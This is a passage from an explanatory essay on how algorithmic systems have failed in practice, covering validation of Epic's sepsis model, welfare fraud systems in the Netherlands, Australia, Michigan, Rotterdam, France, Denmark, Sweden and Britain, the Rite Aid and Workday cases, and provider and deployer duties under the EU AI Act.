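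Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis model on 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems that had all retrained it. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity in the table is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model did not flag.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
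|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site. Even so, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The Michigan figure follows from the others. Of 10,000 encounters there, 4.1%, or 410, involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of those, or 246. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 9,590, which is about 1,630. The positive predictive value is then

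246 / (246 + 1,630) = 0.13

For half of its alerts to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only 246 of the 9,590 without sepsis, a specificity of more than 97%. The base rate also explains why MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The difference in thresholds is a practical reason to test locally. Emory identified 60% of cases with a threshold of 37, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to identify the same share. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases without knowing it.

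The 60% also excludes some patients. The new model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the hospital has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we include them, the model found 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

The second version did much better on the question that Kamran and colleagues raised. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before any order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found almost no drop when they excluded predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate test. These results are good evidence that the second version does more than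 detect orders doctors have already placed.

However, a high AUROC can come partly from easy comparisons, such as ranking a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, and 68% of those were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so its AUROC of 0.63 is not directly comparable with the newer figures. When Wong and colleagues ran both models on the same encounters, the old model's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84.

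The result also depends on what the researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. They first gave each stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Then they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a patient who sets off five false alerts takes up more time than a patient who sets off one.

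Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts that mattered. Muting may still be worth it if staff would otherwise ignore every alert, but a hospital needs to test the model with muting switched on.

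Epic responded to Patel and colleagues that most of the studies they reviewed tested its first-generation models. The company told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. The newer results largely support Epic on the model's accuracy, but they don't help patients in the organisations that still use the first version. Epic's advice also came too late for hospitals that had relied on the original information sheet.

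### Did the model harm patients?

These studies establish that the first version predicted poorly, but not that it injured anyone. Doctors may still have treated patients the system missed. At Michigan, they had usually ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

Harm is still plausible. Kamran and colleagues note that false alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw attention away from patients who do have sepsis. Staff who see too many false alarms may start ignoring the true ones. Others may trust the model too much and feel reassured when there is no alert. Researchers would have to track what staff did after each alert and what happened to the patients to know how often any of this occurred. The validation studies compared scores with diagnoses, and Wong and colleagues state that theirs was not designed to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

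The evidence of benefit is also weak. In 2021 Epic said that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after the model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the model improves outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began, but the researchers identified cases from billing codes and simply compared outcomes before and after the change.

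A comparison of that kind can show an improvement when nobody's health has changed. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis in a year and 20 of the patients die. The next year it introduces alerts, which prompt doctors to look harder. They record another 100 cases with 20 deaths, plus 50 mild cases with one death that they would previously have overlooked. The death rate falls from 20% to 14% (21 of 150), although the alerts saved no one. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model. A randomised trial, in which the patients whose doctors see the alerts are chosen at random, would be much better evidence than any of these comparisons.

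### Does it work, and for whom?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that people should ask whether an AI system works before they ask whether it is fair. Critics, regulators and vendors tend to assume that a product does what its maker claims, and then argue about bias, privacy or misuse. Some of the failures in the paper come from systems built for tasks that no system could perform, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Other systems have design faults, break down in conditions their builders did not expect, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Raji and colleagues want the people who sell and deploy a system to show that it works before anyone has to prove that it does harm.

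The first sepsis model shows why it helps to ask whether a model works before asking whether it works equally well for every group. If its AUROC before doctors acted had been 0.47 for every ethnic group, it would have passed a test of equal accuracy while being useless to all of them. For the second version, Wong and colleagues did compare accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other major differences.

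Whether a system works depends on what it is for and who it is for. The care-programme algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs well but was bad at identifying the sickest patients. A system can also work better for some groups of patients than for others. In the Boston study, the second sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 for patients under 34, 0.7% of whom developed sepsis, but 0.75 for patients over 69, 7% of whom did. The overall figure of 0.86 would badly mislead a hospital with mostly elderly patients.

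## Why have systems that look for benefit fraud failed so often?

Welfare agencies can't check every claim, so many use software to choose which ones to examine, and some have let it decide who owes money. Like the systems in hospitals and police forces, several of these had the wrong target, poor data or no proper test. Their mistakes affected people with little money and little power to object. A patient wrongly flagged by a sepsis model may get an unnecessary visit from a nurse, but a claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud system can lose her rent money while trying to prove she did nothing wrong.

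### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state gives working parents an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays the allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether the family was entitled to it. In 2013 Dutch television reported that a Bulgarian gang had claimed benefits using false addresses, and politicians demanded tougher controls.

That year the tax authority introduced a model, described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), that gave each application a risk score. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. It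 fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for keeping a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

The consequences of a check depended on a repayment rule that was separate from the model. If parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share of the childcare bill, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the state pays €9,000 of it. The parents owe the other €1,000 but can prove they paid only €800. A proportional rule would treat €9,800 as the cost of the care and cover 90% of that, or €8,820, so the parents would have to return €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to return the full €9,000. Officials could also decide that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary repayment plan.

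The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, but he remained prime minister after the next election.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

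Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes the model as one of several methods of selecting parents and says it is unclear how large a role it played. Fraud teams also chose whole groups of parents because those parents used a particular childminding agency. Officials searched for applicants by nationality without using the model.

In the example of the €10,000 bill, a proportional rule would have cut the family's debt to €180, although the same biased model would still have sent too many foreign parents for checks. With the old rule and random selection, nationality would have mattered less, but a family that officials happened to pick would still have owed €9,000. The model therefore helped to determine who suffered, but most of the financial ruin came from the law and the officials who applied it. The discrimination came from both the model and the officials, and the published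 evidence does not allow a more exact division.

By the end of 2025 the Dutch state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the government's answers to questions from the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then.

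The recovery operation has also made many mistakes. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of the total. Courts ordered the compensation office to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and the office missed 14,083 of those deadlines. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open.

The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to extra damages by the end of 2027. In September 2026, the foundation that handles most of these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). New claims were still arriving. Between April and June 2026, 286 parents applied for extra damages, according to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen.

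In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state was also liable to the children of one affected mother (Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). For eight years the tax authority had reclaimed or withheld large sums, partly by deducting them from her housing, health and child benefits. Each deduction left the family less able to pay the next demand, and the court found that the state could have foreseen the result. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that its ruling did not make the state liable to every victim's children.

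### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not use machine learning. It applied a fixed rule to data from the tax office, and the rule was wrong.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. From 2016 the government's system divided a person's annual wages by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly wages the person had reported. If the two differed, the government asked the person to explain. Someone who did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, could receive a debt based on the average.

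Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual wages are A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While on benefits (13 fortnights) |
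|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Wages according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Correct benefit | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit according to the average | Not claimed | A$125 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$425 |

With averaged wages of A$1,000, her benefit falls by half of A$850, or A$425. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of A$5,525, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone with the same wages every fortnight, but it fails when earnings vary, which is common among people who need benefits for only part of a year.

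Officials had used averages before, but they had usually contacted employers or examined the case first. Robodebt removed most of that work and left claimants to disprove the debt. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more.

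The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of the earlier refunds and compensation.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, also worked mainly by fixed rules. From October 2013 it compared what people had told the state's unemployment agency with what their employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, which was the same error as Robodebt's on a smaller scale.

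When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after finding work. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically rule that they had committed fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without any human involvement and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were wrong, which gives the system a positive predictive value of about 7%. The agency also reviewed 31,206 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. But a 44% error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud, which suggests that agencies can't count on human review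 to make an unreliable system safe.

Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action, nine years after the first false accusations.

### Inside Rotterdam's model

Robodebt and MiDAS show that a fraud system can do great damage without learning from data. Rotterdam's system did use machine learning, and outsiders know far more about it than about most others. Lighthouse Reports spent two years obtaining the model, its code and information about its training data. The city refused to release the training data itself for privacy reasons, but accidentally left the records, without names, in a file of charts.

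From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and each year it investigated roughly the top 1,000. Officials could request bank statements or visit people's homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out how many people lived there. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayments.

The model combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person, and used 315 inputs. These included age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills, past relationships and caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. One input recorded the person's language as a number. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted it did not know what that code meant.

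The labels came only from people the city had already investigated, who were not a representative sample. The city had chosen some of them at random, but others had come to its attention through anonymous tips or campaigns against a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those selected at random. The labels also did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes.

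Young people were almost absent from the data. People under 27 made up about 7% of welfare recipients, so a representative dataset would have contained about 880 of them, but this one had 52. Age was still the most important input by far, and younger people got higher scores.

To isolate the effect of a single characteristic, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data that differed only in that characteristic and ran both through the model. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. The reporters also compared the scores of real groups. They counted a person as flagged if their score would have placed them in the top 10% of scores in the training data.

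| Group more likely to be flagged | Compared with | Times as likely | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.25 | Same records, one characteristic changed |
| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch | 2.2 | Same records, several characteristics changed |
| People in financial difficulty | Everyone else | More than 2 | Real groups compared |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 | Same records, several characteristics changed |

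These figures show which people the model gave high risk scores, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. The reporters could not check this because the city did not release the labels recording who had actually broken a rule. If young people did make more mistakes on their forms, an accurate model would also give them higher scores. But Rotterdam had little basis for believing that they made more mistakes, because its data included only 52 young people.

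Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Later internal assessments found bias. The city changed the model's inputs four times but could not remove the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021. It accepted the overall findings and said that its next system should be easy to explain and have no appearance of bias.

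### France, Denmark and Sweden

The French family benefits agency has scored households since 2010. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions of its model, in which a low income, unemployment and receiving a disability benefit while working all raised the score. The model predicted overpayments, a much broader category than fraud. People with unstable jobs and complicated benefits have more to report and so make more mistakes, and a model that predicts overpayments will flag them for investigation even if they are honest. The agency has defended the model as a way to find errors, but that distinction may matter little to a family under investigation. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the agency from using the model.

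*Coded Injustice* (Amnesty International, 2024) examined Denmark's system. One model looked for people who falsely claimed to be single, partly from unusual living arrangements, and another used ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Denmark's benefits agency rejected the criticism. Amnesty lacked the results by group needed to measure discrimination, so its case rests mainly on the choice of inputs.

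The evidence from Sweden is better because the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and Lighthouse Reports obtained outcomes as well as scores. The system chose which parents to check among those claiming benefits for staying home with a sick child. In 2024 the reporters found that it disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes, including many who had claimed correctly. The labels would have made the same kind of comparison possible in Rotterdam.

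### The authorities' case

Governments have good reasons to look for both overpayments and underpayments of benefits. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that benefit claimants in Britain were overpaid by £9.5 billion and underpaid by £4 billion in one year. The overpayments include mistakes as well as fraud. A system trained only to find money owed to the state will not look for underpayments.

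Checks can also help claimants. Rotterdam argued that a person who has forgotten to report a change is better off if the city notices before the debt grows. The Dutch childcare affair, in which families faced demands covering several years at once, supports this argument, provided that officials correct early mistakes rather than punish them.

The authorities' strongest argument for using models is that people were already biased. A neighbour may report a family out of dislike, and an official may investigate all the young men in one district. A model can at least be tested twice on the same records, as Lighthouse Reports did, which isn't possible with an official's memory. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, partly for this reason.

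A model still has to be better than the alternatives. According to internal documents, Rotterdam's model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If 21% of welfare recipients have broken a rule, 1,000 random investigations would find about 210 of them, and 1,000 chosen by the model would find about 315. That is a real gain, but the city would still investigate about 685 people who had done nothing wrong, chosen partly by age and language. Random selection would spread the burden evenly and produce sound data on how common mistakes are.

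### Why the errors lasted

In each country, many people knew early on that they had been wrongly accused, but this information seldom reached the system, because an agency that assumes people are guilty unless they prove otherwise can mistake a failure to reply for an admission of guilt.

Suppose a system flags 100 innocent people and the agency asks them for documents from three years ago. Sixty don't reply or can't find the papers, 20 pay because they fear a larger penalty, and 20 appeal and win. The agency records the first 80 as confirmed fraud, so the system appears to be 80% accurate when its true accuracy is zero. If the agency trains a new model on these records, the 80 innocent people become examples of fraudsters, and the model learns whom the agency suspects and who is bad at defending themselves.

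Robodebt and MiDAS did not need such labels, because their designers had written the mistaken assumption into the rules. But putting the burden of proof on the accused hid the mistake in the same way, because each unanswered letter or questionnaire looked like another debt or fraud that the system had found.

Appeals often did not lead to wider correction of these errors. Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule when parents went to court. In Australia, tribunal members began ruling in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's higher division, which publishes its decisions, so other claimants did not hear of the rulings and the scheme continued for more than two years. In Michigan, people could miss the appeal deadline because they had never seen the accusation.

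Appeals therefore have to expose faults in the system as well as settle individual cases. People can afford to appeal if the agency stops collecting the debt while their case is open. If the agency counts successful appeals as system errors and publishes the total, someone may notice a recurring fault. The agency would also find errors among people who never appeal if it had staff check a random sample of flagged cases without knowing the score and required them to find the evidence themselves.

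### Britain's live test

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026). Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people with low incomes or no work. The DWP says that staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

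In early October, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and what the results were for groups protected by equality law. The DWP answered on 22 October that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no results by group (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). Its answer is compatible with the test, because the model picks claims for a Targeted Case Review. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, such a review checks whether a payment is correct and may find it too high, too low or fraudulent. But a claimant has to produce the same documents whatever the check is called.

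The DWP also explained in its answer that it plans to use the reviews more widely to help keep its promise to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of the 2030–31 financial year. It put benefit fraud at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22.

An older model, which looks for fraud in requests for advances (loans to people waiting for their first payment), has contributed very little to such savings. In a letter to MPs in December 2025, the DWP estimated that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected. That is at most about £710 a request. The department credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal analysis of a model used on Universal Credit claims had found differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status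 and nationality. The DWP has told MPs that its use of machine learning is nothing to worry about, according to The Stack.

Requiring a person to make the decision does not protect claimants from the strain of the review itself. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a 64-year-old woman from Bristol describes a series of reviews that began in August 2024. Nothing in the article suggests that a model selected her claim. The DWP knew that she had a history of suicidal thoughts, and her doctor warned it about the effect of the reviews. After the first review, the DWP told her to repay nearly £2,000. An independent examiner found that the department had given her wrong advice and awarded her £250.

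The DWP began the next review less than three months after the first had ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised and paused the review, then restarted it in March 2026. It opened another on 12 November. She complained again, and about a week later the examiner upheld an earlier complaint that the DWP had not answered her requests to speak to its welfare team, and recommended a payment of £100. The same day, the DWP told her that there would be no more reviews.

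## Who answers for the harm?

The Dutch parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts for the childcare benefits affair. When so many people are at fault, each can blame the others. Machine learning adds more people, often at different organisations. One company chooses the target and trains the model, a hospital buys it and sets the threshold, and a nurse decides what to do about each alert. If a patient is harmed, each of them will have controlled only part of what went wrong.

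### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands, an idea from political theory, to software. The person who most directly causes a harm may not have made the decision behind it, and whoever did may not have foreseen the harm. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty code, missing safety locks and weak testing all contributed. In the Dutch affair, a family could owe €9,000 because one team built a biased model, an official doubted the family's paperwork, and a judge upheld the repayment rule. Nissenbaum wanted the producers of high-impact software to pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove they were careless.

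Often one person gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over the system. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the test driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

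David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus's *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023) draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers. Programmers divide software into modules so that nobody has to understand the whole. Many of the engineers divided responsibility in the same way and saw checking for harm as a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain. The first Epic sepsis model had this problem, because Epic expected hospitals to tune it and many hospitals switched it on without testing it. Interviews can't show how often this attitude leads to harm, but they explain how a check that everyone considers necessary can be missed.

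### The buyer: Rite Aid

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The system compared camera images of customers with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to an employee's phone when it found a match. Most entries on the list included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

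The FTC (2023) alleges in its complaint that Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy. The supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid ran a pilot without measuring how often the alerts were wrong, expanded to more stores, and again asked for no test results when it changed suppliers. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

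The second supplier's software let staff record whether a match was wrong, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts. One picture, which a store in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

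The FTC held Rite Aid responsible, even though its shop staff often exceeded their instructions. When the instruction in an alert was only to observe someone or offer customer service, staff more often recorded asking the person to leave. But the alerts generally did not include confidence scores for the matches. Staff training was supposed to last an hour or two, Rite Aid rarely checked that employees had received it, and the materials hardly mentioned false matches.

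More accurate software would not have removed all of the unfairness. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Even a system that was equally accurate for everyone would still have affected customers in those areas more.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. The company told Legal Dive that it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended it more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation. But many of the FTC's figures come from Rite Aid's own records.

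The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them. Before using any other biometric surveillance, or face recognition after the ban, it would have to test the system under conditions close to real use, and repeat the test every year. The tests had to measure how often the system was wrong and whether its errors differed by race, sex, age or disability. Rite Aid would also have to review the watchlist every month and remove any picture linked to two or more errors. It could not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that the system was likely to be accurate.

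These rules would have caught most of the failures in the complaint, but the order came years after the harm and imposed no fine. Rite Aid was already bankrupt, and it closed its last stores in 2025, well before the ban would have ended. The two suppliers' disclaimers did not protect Rite Aid from the FTC, but the suppliers were not defendants, and the order did not require them to test what they sold to other customers.

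### The seller: Mobley v. Workday

Another American case tests whether the seller of the software can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the rejections often arrived within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

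American laws against job discrimination cover employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an agent. According to the law firm Akin Gump, she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A spreadsheet program has no such role, so its maker is not an agent.

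Her ruling, which Mondaq quotes, gives the example of a software company that deliberately builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and does not tell the employers who use it. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so there might be nobody to answer for the intentional discrimination if the law did not cover the software company. Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, quotes her warning against an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers".

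This decision only allowed the case to continue. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The remaining claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. In May 2025 she provisionally let people over 40 bring an age claim together. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believes this was the first such decision in the country about AI in hiring. More than 15,000 people have joined.

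Workday has kept trying to narrow the case. According to HR Dive, it argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts had already taken. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, an order in March changed little. In June the judge ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim about proxies to proceed, such as a gap in employment history that could indicate illness. Workday replies that its tools consider only job qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

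In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of everyone in the affected groups. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday is using the problem of many hands as a legal defence, but its account may be true, and if so, a single verdict for millions of applicants would be hard to justify.

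Workday also argues that the experiences of the applicants prove nothing, because the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail anyway. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024, and employers made about 27 million offers, fewer than eight for every 100 applications.

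Suppose 8% of older applicants normally get an offer and a biased tool halves that to 4%. The rejection rate rises only from 92% to 96%, so rejected applicants would tell almost the same stories with or without the tool, even though it denied offers to half of those who would otherwise have received them. To find such an effect, someone would have to compare offer rates by age with the tool on and off. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age, and that their expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

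The judge will hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, but the ruling on agents already matters to sellers. It means that arguing "our customers make the decisions" may not be enough to get a case dismissed.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

American courts are working out who is responsible after harm has occurred, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties in advance. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and public benefits, and to AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act gives providers (roughly, the developers) different duties from deployers.

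| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for bias | Make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them |
| Testing | Test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and state its accuracy in the instructions | Follow the instructions; public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on people's rights before first use |
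| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the training and authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collect data on performance after release and report serious incidents | Watch the system in use, keep its logs, and suspend it and tell the provider if it appears to pose a risk |

This division of duties addresses the gap that Widder and Nafus found, because neither the provider nor the deployer can claim that monitoring is entirely the other's job. It also guards against moral crumple zones, at least on paper, since a deployer can't assign an untrained employee to oversee the system. An organisation can be both provider and deployer. A city that commissions a fraud model and runs it under its own name, as Rotterdam did, would probably have both sets of duties.

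The Act is weak on testing. It requires the provider to test the system but does not explicitly require every deployer to measure its accuracy on local people before relying on it. A European hospital could follow a sepsis model's instructions without repeating the kind of test that showed how poorly Epic's first version performed in Michigan. The monitoring that the Act requires might reveal the problem later, if staff record which alerts were wrong.

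Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. The delay gives them time to prepare, but people screened by these systems must wait longer for the protection.

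Breaking these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines do not go to the people harmed, who have to rely on other laws for compensation. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposal to make compensation easier to claim. New EU rules on defective products, due to take effect on 9 December 2026, apply to software, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who lost a job because of a biased score.

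### Why practitioners are rarely sued

These legal duties fall mainly on organisations. The FTC's complaint describes how Rite Aid's officers and employees planned and ran the face recognition programme, but it names only two companies as defendants. Mobley sued Workday, not the people who built its models. The American states that sued OpenAI also made their claims against the company.

People harmed by a system have practical reasons to sue the company rather than the employees who built it. Employers are usually liable for what their staff do at work, and they have more money than their staff. American courts have mostly held that the main federal law on job discrimination does not allow claims against individual employees. They have also been reluctant to let people sue programmers for malpractice, as patients can sue doctors.

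Individuals face prosecution when they knowingly take part in a crime. James Liang, an engineer at Volkswagen, helped develop software that he knew was meant to cheat emissions tests, and in 2017 an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. A data scientist who chooses a poor target in good faith is in a very different position, even though her professional code may expect her to speak up about risks she notices.

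It is probably right that she doesn't face ruin for an honest mistake. A junior employee often can't stop a launch, and people who fear a lawsuit have a reason to hide errors. But if only the company is responsible, checking for harm may be nobody's job. The Rite Aid order is a compromise. The company had to put a qualified employee in charge of any biometric surveillance programme. Each year, it also had to give its board a written assessment and have its chief executive certify that it was following the order. Under those requirements, a named person would have had to know whether the tests had taken place.

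### What makes an organisation withdraw a system

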